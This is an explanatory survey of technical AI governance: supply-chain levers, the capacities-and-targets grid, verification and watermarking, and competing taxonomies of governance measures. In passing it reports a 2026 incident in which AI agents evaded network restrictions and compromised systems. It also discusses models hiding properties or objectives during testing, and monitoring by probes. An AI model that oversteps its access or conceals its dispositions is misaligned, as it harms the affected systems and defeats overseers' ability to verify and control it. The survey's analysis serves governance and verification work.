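# Taxonomies of technical AI governance: the levers for governing frontier models and how they are classified

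## What technical AI governance is and what it can act on

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that needs engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists. It consists of the analysis and tools that help governments, companies and outsiders set rules for AI, check whether developers follow them, and enforce them. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The tools range from a counter on a chip that logs how much computation the chip has done to a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Researchers have proposed dozens of these tools, many still speculative, and have tried to classify them in several ways. Each tool acts at a particular point in making or using a model, and a particular company or person controls that point, so the classifications are hard to understand without knowing how a model is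 made.

### From chips and data to daily use

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, puts NVIDIA's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. Some developers own their chips, and others rent them from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Cloud providers charge by use, so they already measure each customer's chip-hours, and they can cut a customer off at once.

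"Compute" is the usual word for these chips and the processing they do. Engineers count processing in FLOP, or floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is a rate, in operations per second, while the compute that went into a model is a total. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice manages 40 per cent of that. The total is

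10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the 10²⁵ mark that the EU's AI Act uses to single out models for extra scrutiny.

The other raw material is data, which comes from web scraping, crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and labelling companies such as Scale AI. The developer's staff then clean it by dropping duplicates, filtering out harmful or private material, and sometimes removing passages that contain dangerous knowledge. They therefore make at least one decision about safety before training starts.

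The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a model is pre-trained. The developer feeds billions or trillions of examples to the model, a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are a very long list of numbers. For practical purposes this list is the model, because anyone who has it can run the model and alter it.

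Fine-tuning is further training that adapts this base model to a purpose. A developer might train it on a large set of radiological images, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or reward answers in mathematics and code that a program can confirm as correct. Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They run these tests themselves, but outside evaluators also examine some models, including the non-profit METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI.

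After testing a model, the developer turns it into a product by building it into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The developer may deploy such a system only internally, where outsiders see very little of it, or sell access over the internet while keeping the weights private. It may also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model and the developer can never recall it, which makes publication more final than almost any other step in the chain.

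Inference is running a trained model to get an output, as happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. For most of the past decade, models improved mainly because developers used more compute for training. Newer "reasoning" models also use more compute at inference, working through intermediate steps before they answer, so a model's abilities depend in part on choices made after training. Outputs can also be used to train other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can spread the stronger model's abilities even if nobody outside the company that built it has seen its weights.

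Deployers are at the far end, building applications such as hiring tools and customer-service chatbots on top of models, along with the people and organisations that use those applications. Curl and Rozenshtein also include marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks. Marketplaces matter, for example, because a person who gets a recipe for something harmful from a chatbot still has to buy the ingredients.

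One company can fill several of these roles. Google rents out compute, supplies data through YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini app. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate the function, whichever company performs it. This leaves open who should act to prevent a given harm. In one of their examples, a system produces plausible but false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that carried the text could have labelled it, and the user could have checked the information. Each of these steps would have imposed some burden, and reasonable people will disagree about who could have prevented the harm with the least.

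### The case for technical work

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (Mauricio, 2022), a forum post, made an early argument for putting engineers to work on these points. It proposed technical work that mainly improves the chances of norms, laws and treaties succeeding. This was a third option for people who thought they could improve the course of AI only through technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) or non-technical policy work. One expert estimated that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people were then doing such work with large-scale risks in mind.

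Mauricio's reasoning ran through enforcement. A rule about AI is worth little unless someone can catch violators and stop or penalise them. Governments and companies, for their part, will be much readier to accept enforcement that does not expose commercial, military or personal secrets and does not cost a fortune. Methods that met both conditions did not exist for AI, so somebody had to build them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on a range of equipment to verify that countries keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The post sorted the work like this:

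- Engineering for enforcement. Hardware engineers might design devices that count a chip's computations, devices on network switches that spot very large training runs, or switches that halt a run without continued authorisation. Software engineers might build tools for auditing models or for finding secret data centres in satellite images, and other specialists might look for hidden chips by their heat and electromagnetic signatures.
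- Information security, to stop thieves from taking models and to let a regulator trust its data without seeing a company's secrets.
- Forecasting of AI development, which could help a regulator decide, for instance, how many FLOP should count as risky.
- Technical standards that turn safety methods into something a regulation can refer to.
- Funding, managing and advising other people who do these things.

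Mauricio later added model evaluations, forecasts of hardware trends, research on cooperation between AI systems, and "AI control" (methods for overseeing and constraining AI systems that may not be trustworthy).

The list is organized by occupation, which helps a reader choosing a career but is not much use to a legislator. Two replies to the post raised points it left out. A software engineer who had moved into policy asked who would wield these tools, since the same tool can serve a good or a bad regulator. Another reader brought up the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which suggests that better verification tools do not always bring an agreement closer. According to Richard Burns, engineers designing the treaty's monitoring system pursued more technical perfection than the parties needed politically, which held up the negotiations and let opponents portray the treaty as a weak guarantee.

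### The definition, and the border with safety research

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its working definition as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" covers the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. In a talk shortly before the paper came out, Bucknall (2024) said that several definitions were possible and that the group had settled on this one. The paper sorts the field's open problems by what a tool lets someone do and by which part of the AI value chain it acts on.

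*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes three ways technical work can help governance. It can identify where action is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in video generation can better predict the risk of deepfakes and show that a response is needed. Technical work can also inform a choice between options. Policymakers can use a better model of how a harm would occur to judge which of two measures would prevent more of it. Finally, it can enhance the options by making rules easier to enforce or comply with. If evaluators could test a model reliably with black-box access, where they can only send it queries, many more outsiders could audit it and a safety requirement would be easier to enforce. The paper compares this work to the software that banks and financial supervisors use for compliance and oversight.

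The boundary with AI safety research is harder to draw. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that aims directly at making AI systems safer, more robust or more capable, except where it supports governance, so they classify work by its purpose rather than its technique. For example, research on models that resist malicious modification could count as safety research because it makes models more robust, but their catalogue includes it because it would give policymakers another way to prevent misuse after release. Mauricio drew the line in much the same place, by asking what the work mainly contributes to. The later addition of AI control doesn't fit this test well, since constraining an untrustworthy system makes it safer whether or not any rule requires it. The boundary probably cannot be made sharp, but it is still useful because it draws attention to whether anyone other than the developer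 could use or rely on the work, which safety researchers often don't need to consider.

Reuel and colleagues caution that many of the tools in their catalogue are hypothetical, and they do not claim that anyone can build them. Some of the aims conflict; for example, wide access to a model can undermine its security. Hardware that lets a government monitor the largest training runs could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same chips legitimately. They also note that some problems, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, have no technical solution.

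### Levers and the rules that use them

A lever is a technical point at which someone can observe, check or constrain how people build or use a model. A regulatory instrument is the legal or voluntary form that puts a lever to use. Suppose an outside evaluator tests whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The test is a lever, and a law that forbids release until an evaluator has run it is an instrument. A weaker instrument, such as a promise, can use the same lever. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Evaluators who get that access will see much more, but a promise doesn't give them the power to delay a release.

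*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Today's independent evaluators, they write, "can look and warn, but not stop". An incident at OpenAI shows how one kind of control can exist without the other, even within a single company. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers who could have acted noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

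The reverse also happens: governments write an instrument for which no lever exists. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy texts from the EU, the United States and China with what engineers could do at the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 obliged companies to report on their plans to train certain powerful models, and the EU's AI Act obliges developers to notify the European Commission about models above its compute threshold. An honest company could comply without difficulty. But the authorities had no method for verifying whether somebody was training a large model without telling them, so the duty rested on the good faith of those who owed it. (President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.)

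### Watermarking, a rule ahead of its technique

Watermarking is the standard example of a policy adopted before the engineering was ready. A watermark is a signal in a model's output that people cannot perceive but a matching detector program can find. The idea spread quickly in 2023 and 2024. Biden's order named watermarking among the techniques for labelling synthetic content, and documents from the EU, the G7 and the British government took it up as well. California's AI Transparency Act, in effect since 2 August 2026, goes further by requiring developers of generative models to enable watermarks and records of where content came from.

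It was unclear throughout whether watermarking would achieve what its sponsors hoped. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues could not say whether existing methods were good enough or would keep working as AI improved. Bucknall's *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (2025) still described the technique as being on shaky foundations, because nobody was certain that a watermark could withstand a determined effort to defeat it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that determined people can remove watermarks, and that output from open-source models that never apply them is unlabelled. More fundamentally, Bucknall questioned what watermarking text is supposed to achieve if a reader can simply reword it. He describes policy as a ladder that runs from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, with each rung needing more technical detail. Watermarking policy had moved well up this ladder before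 anyone had clearly defined its aim.

Even a rough classification would have shown the limits of watermarking early. Watermarking acts on a model's outputs and supports verification by letting someone confirm that content came from a model. The developer has to insert the mark, a platform or reader has to run the detector, and anyone in between can try to remove the mark. Detecting a mark is decent evidence that a machine produced the content. If the detector finds nothing, the content may have come from a person, from an open-weight model whose operator never added a mark, or from marked text that someone paraphrased. Watermarking could therefore be fairly useful to a lawmaker who wants news feeds to label images from cooperative companies, but it would do little for one who wants to catch propagandists, who can choose a model that doesn't add marks. Both lawmakers could vote for the same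 bill, and nobody could judge whether it had worked until they said which result they wanted.

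## The grid of capacities and targets

Reuel and colleagues introduced a grid of capacities and targets in 2024 and kept it in the 2025 journal version of their paper. The rows are capacities, the things a regulator, auditor or developer might need to be able to do. The columns are targets, the parts of the AI value chain they would do them to. Watermarking, for example, is placed in the grid according to what it acts on, a model's outputs, and what it helps people do, which is verify where content came from.

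### Six capacities and four targets

The six capacities are:

- Assessment, the ability to evaluate AI systems, through technical tests and through study of their effects on society.
- Access, the ability to interact with a system, including its internals, and to get data and information about it without too high a cost to privacy.
- Verification, the ability to confirm what somebody has claimed about a system's development, behaviour, capabilities or safety.
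- Security, the protection of a system's parts against unauthorised access, use or tampering.
- Operationalization, the work of turning principles, laws and policy goals into technical procedures and standards.
- Ecosystem monitoring, the study of how AI development and use are changing, and with what effects.

The grid has four targets. Data covers the datasets developers use to train, fine-tune and test models, and those a running system consults. Compute is the hardware used to build and run systems. "Models and algorithms" covers the software, the model's design and its weights. Deployment is the use of systems in the world, including the resulting outputs and effects.

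The first four capacities combine with the four targets to make sixteen cells. Here is one plain example for each.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding illegal images in a training set | Telling an AI training run from other heavy computing | Testing whether a model can write working malware | Measuring how a chatbot tutor affects pupils |
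| **Access** | Letting researchers search a training set without exposing personal details | Giving university researchers time on large clusters | Letting outside auditors examine a model whose weights are private | Letting researchers study chat logs without identifying users |
| **Verification** | Confirming that a developer trained a model on the dataset it named | Confirming that exported chips are in the declared country | Confirming that a company trained a model itself and did not steal it | Confirming that the public gets the model that auditors tested |
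| **Security** | Stopping users from extracting private training data through a chatbot | Making chips that resist tampering | Preventing the theft of weights | Catching attempts to trick a chatbot past its safeguards |

Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring have no cells because each spans more than one target. Bucknall illustrates operationalization with compute thresholds. Engineers propose several ways to count the compute that went into a model. Policymakers may find that one method would cover more than the handful of models they intended, and ask the engineers to revise it. The threshold is an amount of compute, but lawmakers choose it based on what they think large models can do, and the duties it triggers may apply at release. Operationalization also includes deciding what a developer should do when a model already on sale turns out to be dangerous. The developer could withdraw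 the model, restrict who can use it or retrain it.

Ecosystem monitoring covers a similarly wide range of targets. Estimating AI's environmental impact requires adding up the effects of chip manufacture, training and years of daily use, and mapping the supply chain involves all four targets. Ecosystem monitoring also includes forecasting AI progress.

Leaving these two capacities out of the grid avoids eight rather artificial cells, but it makes operationalization easy to overlook, even though every tool in the table needs it. For example, confirming that chips are in the declared country cannot become a rule until someone decides how precise the location must be, how often to check it and how many false alarms to tolerate.

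### How the grid was made

Reuel and colleagues drew up a list of capacities based on earlier classifications of governance work. A focus group of experts then tested whether the list was exhaustive. Reuel and colleagues later added the targets, which turned the list into a grid. An appendix to the paper compares the grid with other schemes.

The grid's targets are adapted from Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which graded the main developers against the European Parliament's draft of the law. Most fell well short, rarely disclosing enough about their data, compute, models or deployment. The grid's columns therefore began as categories of information a company should disclose. They suit that purpose well because each covers something a company can document. They are less suited to describing the people involved, and there is no column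 for the staff who build a model or the board that approves its release.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, 2026) uses a single list instead of a grid, sorting 16 problems under training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment and ecosystem monitoring. These headings mix targets with capacities. This does little harm in a paper about one kind of model, and it lets the headings follow where the work is done. But a list doesn't require its makers to consider every pairing of capacity and target, as a grid does. It also has no empty cells, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing subject is unneeded or was overlooked.

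Some pairings of capacity and target fit awkwardly. In the access row, three of the cells are about outsiders' access to a company's datasets, models, and user conversations, while the compute cell is about academics who cannot afford enough chips to do research. Both are reasonable concerns, but they involve different kinds of access, and a policy that gave every university a cluster would not help anyone inspect a frontier model.

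Later authors have mostly used the parts of the grid they needed. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern models at inference, treats the grid as the outline of a research programme. It also describes a related taxonomy by Arslan that covers only evaluation, access and verification.

### Verification across the four targets

Verification starts when a company makes a claim about its system and someone else, who may have good reason to doubt it, wants evidence.

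Suppose a developer says that it trained a model on a particular dataset and nothing else. It could give a verifier the dataset, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stretches and checks whether the code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. The results will not match exactly, because chips doing the same job can round numbers slightly differently. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. It is harder still to confirm that a developer left something out, such as a set of copyrighted novels. An outsider can test whether the model predicts passages from them suspiciously well, but it may have learned a famous passage from quotations elsewhere.

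For compute, the claims are about where chips are and what their owner has run on them. The hardware or the cloud provider's records could supply evidence, but it is difficult to collect without exposing the owner's code and data.

Some claims about a model concern its origin. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, a developer logs checkpoints and training steps to show that it trained the model itself, but researchers have found ways to forge a convincing log for much less than the cost of training. Other claims concern what the model can do or is disposed to do. Tests of behaviour can show that a capability is present, and they are often adequate for limits on bias, but they cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, however many the model passes. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that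 hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

Evidence from inside the model may work better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. An outside verifier would need the model's weights and activations to repeat this, and current rules do not provide them. Verifying models therefore depends on access to them, although the grid puts verification and access in separate rows.

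Once a model is on sale, customers and regulators need to know that it is the one the auditors tested. A company could swap in a cheaper version, and most users would probably not notice. In principle, the company could use cryptography to prove which model it is running. It would publish a digital fingerprint of the audited weights and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that weights with this fingerprint produced it. The proof would reveal nothing else about the weights. For large models, though, producing such a proof has taken far more computing than producing the answer. Even an honest company will also want to update the model or connect it to new sources of information, after which the audit no longer describes the system in use.

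Verifying claims about one target may not be enough to enforce a rule. For example, a law might ban the deployment of any model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses. A developer submits a clean dataset, and a verifier confirms that training on it produces a certain set of weights. The developer could still have trained those weights further on viral genomes, using chips it never reported, and could then sell the altered version. To enforce the ban, a regulator would need to check the data, account for the compute and link the audited weights to the product. Funding only dataset verification would produce a useful tool but leave the ban easy to evade.

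### Deployment across the four capacities

Now keep the target fixed and change the capacity. Take a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health.

A health ministry assessing the chatbot would want to know whether its users end up healthier or sicker, which no test before release can establish. Companies publish very little about these effects. Bucknall cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers grade developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 89 per cent for capabilities, 47 for risks, 31 for mitigations and 15 for impacts. He suggests that they may score low on impacts partly because they have no good way to measure them, and so may have little to report.

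The most direct evidence of how people use the chatbot is in the company's logs. People tell it things they would tell few others, so researchers need a way to study the logs without learning who the patients are. Deleting names may not be enough if the rest of a conversation identifies the patient. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate their conversations, but volunteers who know a stranger will read their chats may avoid the questions a health ministry cares about.

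Verification again raises the problem of substitution, because a study of last year's chatbot is little evidence about this year's if the company has replaced the model. Security covers attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards, as well as questions whose answers would help both toxicologists and poisoners. Ideally, the company would recognise such questions and answer them only for people with a legitimate need. The same cell includes research on models that resist harmful retraining, which matters mostly after a developer has published the weights.

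The deployment column shows whose cooperation the ministry needs. If a company hosts the chatbot, the ministry depends on that company for nearly everything. If a clinic runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no logs to share, cannot screen questions, and does not know whether the clinic has altered the weights. Surveys and hospital records would still provide some information about patients' health, but the ministry would have to deal with each clinic separately. A reader who looks only at this column may also overlook earlier, cheaper measures, such as removing bad medical advice from the training data.

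Many policy problems span several rows and columns of the grid. Bucknall uses the grid to discuss one such problem, which he calls information deficits. Officials need to know what AI can do, how people use it and where companies are developing it, whether they are writing rules, deciding against regulation or buying AI. Getting this information requires evaluations, outside oversight, monitoring of the field and incident reports, each of which draws on several cells. For example, the OECD and others collect reports of incidents, but much of this work relies on cases that are already public. A confidential reporting scheme would catch more, but its designers would have to decide what to ask for, obtain it from companies and keep private details safe. The grid can help them check that they haven't missed a step, but it doesn't show what order the steps should go in.

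### Overlaps and gaps

Reuel and colleagues say that their capacities are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Hardware mechanisms, for example, belong in at least four cells of the grid. In a summary of the paper for policymakers, they suggest that these mechanisms could give outsiders private access to datasets and models, and verify both the use of computing power and the results of an audit. They add that the technology is largely unproven for these purposes, so an entry in a cell does not mean that the problem is close to being solved.

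The line between assessment and verification is probably the hardest to maintain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model are true. It nevertheless treats the two as one area, because legal instruments often do, and records the type of mechanism so that readers can separate them again. This is sensible for a comparison of laws, since a single duty to "test and certify" a model would otherwise appear twice.

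Separating assessment from verification is useful to someone designing a lever. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge. A regulator may doubt that the test was any good, which is a problem of assessment, or that the developer ran it properly on the model it is selling, which is a problem of verification. A better test would settle only the first doubt. The distinction is easy to miss with hidden objectives, where, Seth and Sankarapu argue, governments ask for proof that such objectives are absent and accept the results of behavioural tests as if they were that proof.

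Enforcement has no row of its own in the grid of Reuel and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by contrast, sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and counts anything that constrains or penalises a violator as enforcement. The grid puts a chip that refuses to run a forbidden job under security, next to defences against thieves. The engineering is similar because someone is trying to defeat the mechanism in both cases. But a thief attacks a system from outside, while the person being restrained may own the chip, have unlimited time with it and break no law by opening it. A reader looking for ways to stop a developer, rather than ways to learn what it is doing, has to gather them from several parts of the grid.

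Reuel and colleagues deliberately make a larger omission by leaving out organizational processes, such as who approves a release, whom an engineer can warn, and whether anyone will listen. This limits the subject to things that engineers and scientists can study, and a scheme that included company management would hardly be about technical governance any more. But it also means the grid misses part of what went wrong in the 2026 incident at OpenAI. The grid would include tools for detecting the agents' unauthorised traffic, but not the company's delay in grasping what its engineers had seen, which better detection might not have shortened at all.

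Reuel and colleagues also take no view on whether the measures they list are desirable. With more than 30 contributors, they may have had little choice, and the paper states that contributors other than the two lead authors need not endorse everything in it. This neutrality lets someone who wants a treaty to halt large training runs and someone who wants light disclosure rules use the same catalogue and at least agree on what they are arguing about. It also means that a modest scheme to remove illegal images from a dataset is presented in the same way as hardware that could let a government switch off a company's data centre, with no indication of which deserves more thought.

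### Techno-solutionism and conflicting capacities

Engineers could build every tool in the grid's sixteen cells and AI might still not be well governed. A government might know the location and workload of every large chip in the world, for example, and still have no agreement at home about whether anyone should train a more capable model. Readers could easily miss this, so the grid is open to the charge of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating a social or political problem as though the right tool would solve it.

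This worry predates AI. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), which argues for public deliberation in AI policy, describes a long tradition of treating policymaking as a technical project. The tradition has produced some groundbreaking methods, but it works poorly when people disagree about what the problem is, or when nobody can tell for some years whether a policy has worked. Both are common in AI policy. For example, people who dispute whether a hiring tool is fair may disagree about what fairness requires, and a more accurate test of the tool would not settle that disagreement.

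Reuel and colleagues anticipated the objection that they believe technical tools are enough. They reject techno-solutionism, regard technical work as one part of a much larger portfolio, and see it "strictly in service of socio-technical, political and other solutions". Their summary for policymakers predicts that a purely techno-solutionist approach would probably fail. This clarifies their own position but does less to prevent others from using the grid in a techno-solutionist way, because the disclaimer isn't built into its rows or columns.

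Politics should come in at operationalization, through the kind of back-and-forth that Bucknall describes for thresholds. If that exchange breaks down, engineers can end up making political decisions that nobody asked them to make. The seemingly technical choice of how to count compute, for example, determines which companies the law covers. The exchange is slow and, as Bucknall says, hard to set up. In the grid's defence, it can also discourage faith in technology. A minister who learns that a proposed ban needs three kinds of verification, none of which works reliably yet, has a good reason to look for another policy.

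The warning about dual-use tools, such as monitoring hardware that could also be used for spying, applies to less intrusive tools too. A cloud provider that can recognise an AI training run from its pattern of chip use learns something about the customer's business. A chatbot that gives sensitive answers only to qualified toxicologists requires its users to be identified, so somebody then holds a list of people and what they asked. Whether such a tool protects the public depends on who runs it and under what restraints, which the grid omits by design.

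Capacities can also conflict, most clearly broad access and security, because every outsider who can examine a model's weights is another person a thief might steal them from. A company can reduce the risk by running an evaluator's tests on its own machines and sending back only the results. The evaluator then has to trust that the company ran the right tests on the right model, so the added security creates a new need for verification. Reuel and colleagues hope that technologies for private access will ease the conflict, perhaps with hardware that can prove what it ran, but they count this among the uses that are largely unproven.

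Goals can conflict even within a single cell. Access to data includes both letting outsiders see the datasets behind a model and preserving the integrity of evaluation data by keeping test questions out of training sets. If evaluators publish their questions, anyone can check the results, but the next model may have been trained on the answers. Keeping the questions secret makes the test useful for longer, but then everyone else has to trust the evaluators' score. A legislator who wants both open evaluation and reliable scores will have to decide how much of each to give up. One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and let a few approved reviewers see the rest.

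## Other ways to sort the levers

The grid sorts levers by what they let someone do and what they act on. Other classifications start from different concerns. A legislator may care more about which company would have to act, and a compliance officer about which part of the company. The classifications are easiest to compare by following one lever through each, such as the know-your-customer check, which requires cloud providers to verify who is renting a lot of computing power and what they intend to do with it.

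The check is already hard to place in the grid of Reuel and colleagues. Its target is compute, since that is what the customer rents. Its capacity is probably verification, because the provider confirms what the customer has said. But a provider that turns away a suspicious customer is also protecting its chips from misuse, which is closer to security. If the provider asks about the customer's plans to recognise an AI training run, that is assessment. Verification of compute is still the best fit.

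### Actors along the supply chain

Curl and Rozenshtein wrote for American state lawmakers, who introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of these "AI legislation". Colorado's law on bias in automated decisions and California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models both count as landmarks, although they have very little in common. To separate such laws, Curl and Rozenshtein ask which harm a bill addresses, what considerations should shape its design, and which actor it targets. The harms fall into six groups: disinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. The actors fall into seven stages:

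1. Chip designers and manufacturers
2. Cloud providers
3. Data suppliers
4. Model developers
5. Application deployers
6. Platforms that help turn outputs into effects, such as marketplaces
7. End users

For each stage, the paper lists possible measures, with the legal status and main weakness of each. It describes cloud providers' customer checks as "in flux" and warns that developers could move to providers outside the United States.

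Seven design factors then help a lawmaker choose among the measures. Two are whether the law should prevent a harm or respond to it, and whether it should strengthen potential victims or weaken attackers. The others are the measure's effect on concentration of power, how far upstream it acts, how easy it is to enforce, who could avoid the harm most cheaply, and whether regulation is the right tool. The factors often conflict. For example, a law that encourages open-weight models may spread power more widely, but it also makes attackers harder to restrain.

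The factor most relevant to the order of the stages is how blunt an intervention is, and Curl and Rozenshtein claim that upstream interventions are blunter. A chip maker cannot tell whether a chip will be used for climate models or weapons, so a restriction on chips affects both. A deployer knows much more about how people use its product, and can forbid political advertisements without restricting other political speech. Upstream measures therefore suit harms that are recognisable without context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that few harms are like this. Detailed knowledge of virology, for instance, could help someone develop either a vaccine or a weapon.

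The claim holds well for the two ends of the chain but less well in between. A data supplier that removes illegal images acts early yet removes almost nothing else, while Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots covers good and bad chatbots alike, even though it acts late. A cloud provider can refuse a single customer, but an export control on chips may cut off a whole country. A measure's precision seems to depend on how much the actor knows about the use, which only roughly follows the actor's position in the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that blunt measures can constrain foreign or anonymous actors whom no court could reach.

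Know-your-customer checks appear at three of their stages. A cloud provider could check who rents its chips, a deployer could screen the users of its application, and a marketplace could verify who is buying chemicals or laboratory equipment. Sorting the levers by actor makes it clear that these checks would stop different people, though all three are modeled on banking law.

### Research tasks and company controls

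Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts governance research into three kinds. Problem-clarifying work estimates, for example, how soon advanced AI might arrive and who is likely to build it. Option-identifying work maps the actors who could shape AI, the levers each holds, and how others could influence the use of those levers. Prescriptive work argues for particular policies.

Research on customer checks could fall under any of these. A study of how much compute a dangerous model needs would clarify the problem and help decide who counts as a large customer. A study of what cloud providers can do about large customers would identify an option. A proposal to make the check compulsory would be prescriptive and belong with other proposals for governing the inputs to AI.

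This is the only scheme here that separates having a lever from being persuaded to use it. A cloud provider may be able to refuse a customer but have no reason to give up the revenue, so someone has to work out who could persuade it. Maas also lists actors and levers on which little or no research turned up, and leaves those entries without references. This helps researchers looking for neglected topics more than it helps lawmakers, because a long list of references under a lever doesn't show that the lever works.

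Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, began with recommendations, most of them for companies. They took 13 widely discussed documents, including a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 1047, and extracted 831 measures for reducing risk. They then sorted these into four categories with 23 subcategories:

- Governance and oversight, with 248 measures, covers boards, risk management, conflicts of interest and protection for whistleblowers.
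- Technical and security controls, with 101, cover the protection of weights, alignment methods and content filters.
- Operational processes, with 295, cover testing, data governance, staged release and the handling of incidents.
- Transparency and accountability, with 171, covers documentation, disclosure of risks, outside access and users' rights.

Many of these measures concern the organizational processes that the grid leaves out. Only 12 per cent of the measures are technical or security controls. But this figure is based on how often the documents recommend a measure, not on how much it matters.

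Saeri and colleagues first tried sorting measures by stage of risk management, by stage in a system's life, by actor, by the risk addressed, or by whether the measure acts on technology or on people. Combining the stage in a system's life with the split between technology and people accommodated the most measures. Sorting by actor, as Curl and Rozenshtein do, worked less well, probably because most of the documents address frontier developers, which would put most measures in one category.

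Because of that focus on developers, the online draft of the *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* mentions know-your-customer (KYC) checks but not the check on cloud customers. It gives "KYC verification requirements" as an example of access management, next to acceptable use policies and limits on fine-tuning, and defines access management as controlling who can use AI systems and for what purposes. A cloud customer, however, rents chips and may never use anyone else's AI system.

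### One lever in five schemes

Another option is to list the proposals without a theory to organize them. Such a list has separate entries for licensing, on-chip mechanisms, red-teaming (letting experts attack a model to find its weaknesses), bug bounties and so on, perhaps grouped loosely by whether they apply before training, after training or after release. The cloud check would be one line in an entry on compute governance, while checks on the users of AI models would have a separate entry much further down. The list is easy to read and extend, since a new proposal doesn't have to fit a scheme. But it doesn't connect the two kinds of check, although each covers people the other would miss.

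| Scheme | Where the cloud check goes | What this brings out | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacities and targets | Verification of compute, with elements of assessment and security | The provider needs evidence for what a customer claims | Who must carry out the check, and who bears the cost |
| Actors | Cloud providers, the second of seven stages | A few companies could do it, and could cut off a customer at once | What technical work would make the check reliable |
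| Research tasks | Options open to compute suppliers, then proposals on AI inputs | Someone has to persuade or oblige providers to use the lever | How well the check would work |
| Organizational controls | Access management, as the nearest fit | A company has to run the check as a routine process | The difference between renting chips and using a model |
| List of proposals | One line under compute governance | What the proposal is, in plain words | Its relation to checks on users of models |

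These differences could affect what a law covers. A legislator who reads about access management might require developers to verify their users. That duty might well deter some misuse, but it would not cover a group that rents 10,000 chips and trains its own model, because the group is not a customer of any developer. A legislator who started from the list of actors would be more likely to notice this gap, because the list has separate entries for cloud providers and developers. But that legislator might assume that a cloud provider can easily see through a false identity or a shell company. The grid has a row for verification, so a legislator using it would be more likely to question that assumption.

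### Overlaps and missing categories

A classification can be tested by checking whether its categories overlap or leave gaps, whether two people would put the same lever in the same category, and whether it helps someone choose a policy.

Each of the five schemes has categories that overlap to some degree. The seven stages are probably the most distinct, because it is usually clear who would have to carry out a measure, even when one company works at several stages. The seven design factors are much less distinct, and Curl and Rozenshtein say that a single measure will involve several of them. Saeri and colleagues report that testing and auditing overlaps with risk management, model safety engineering and outside access.

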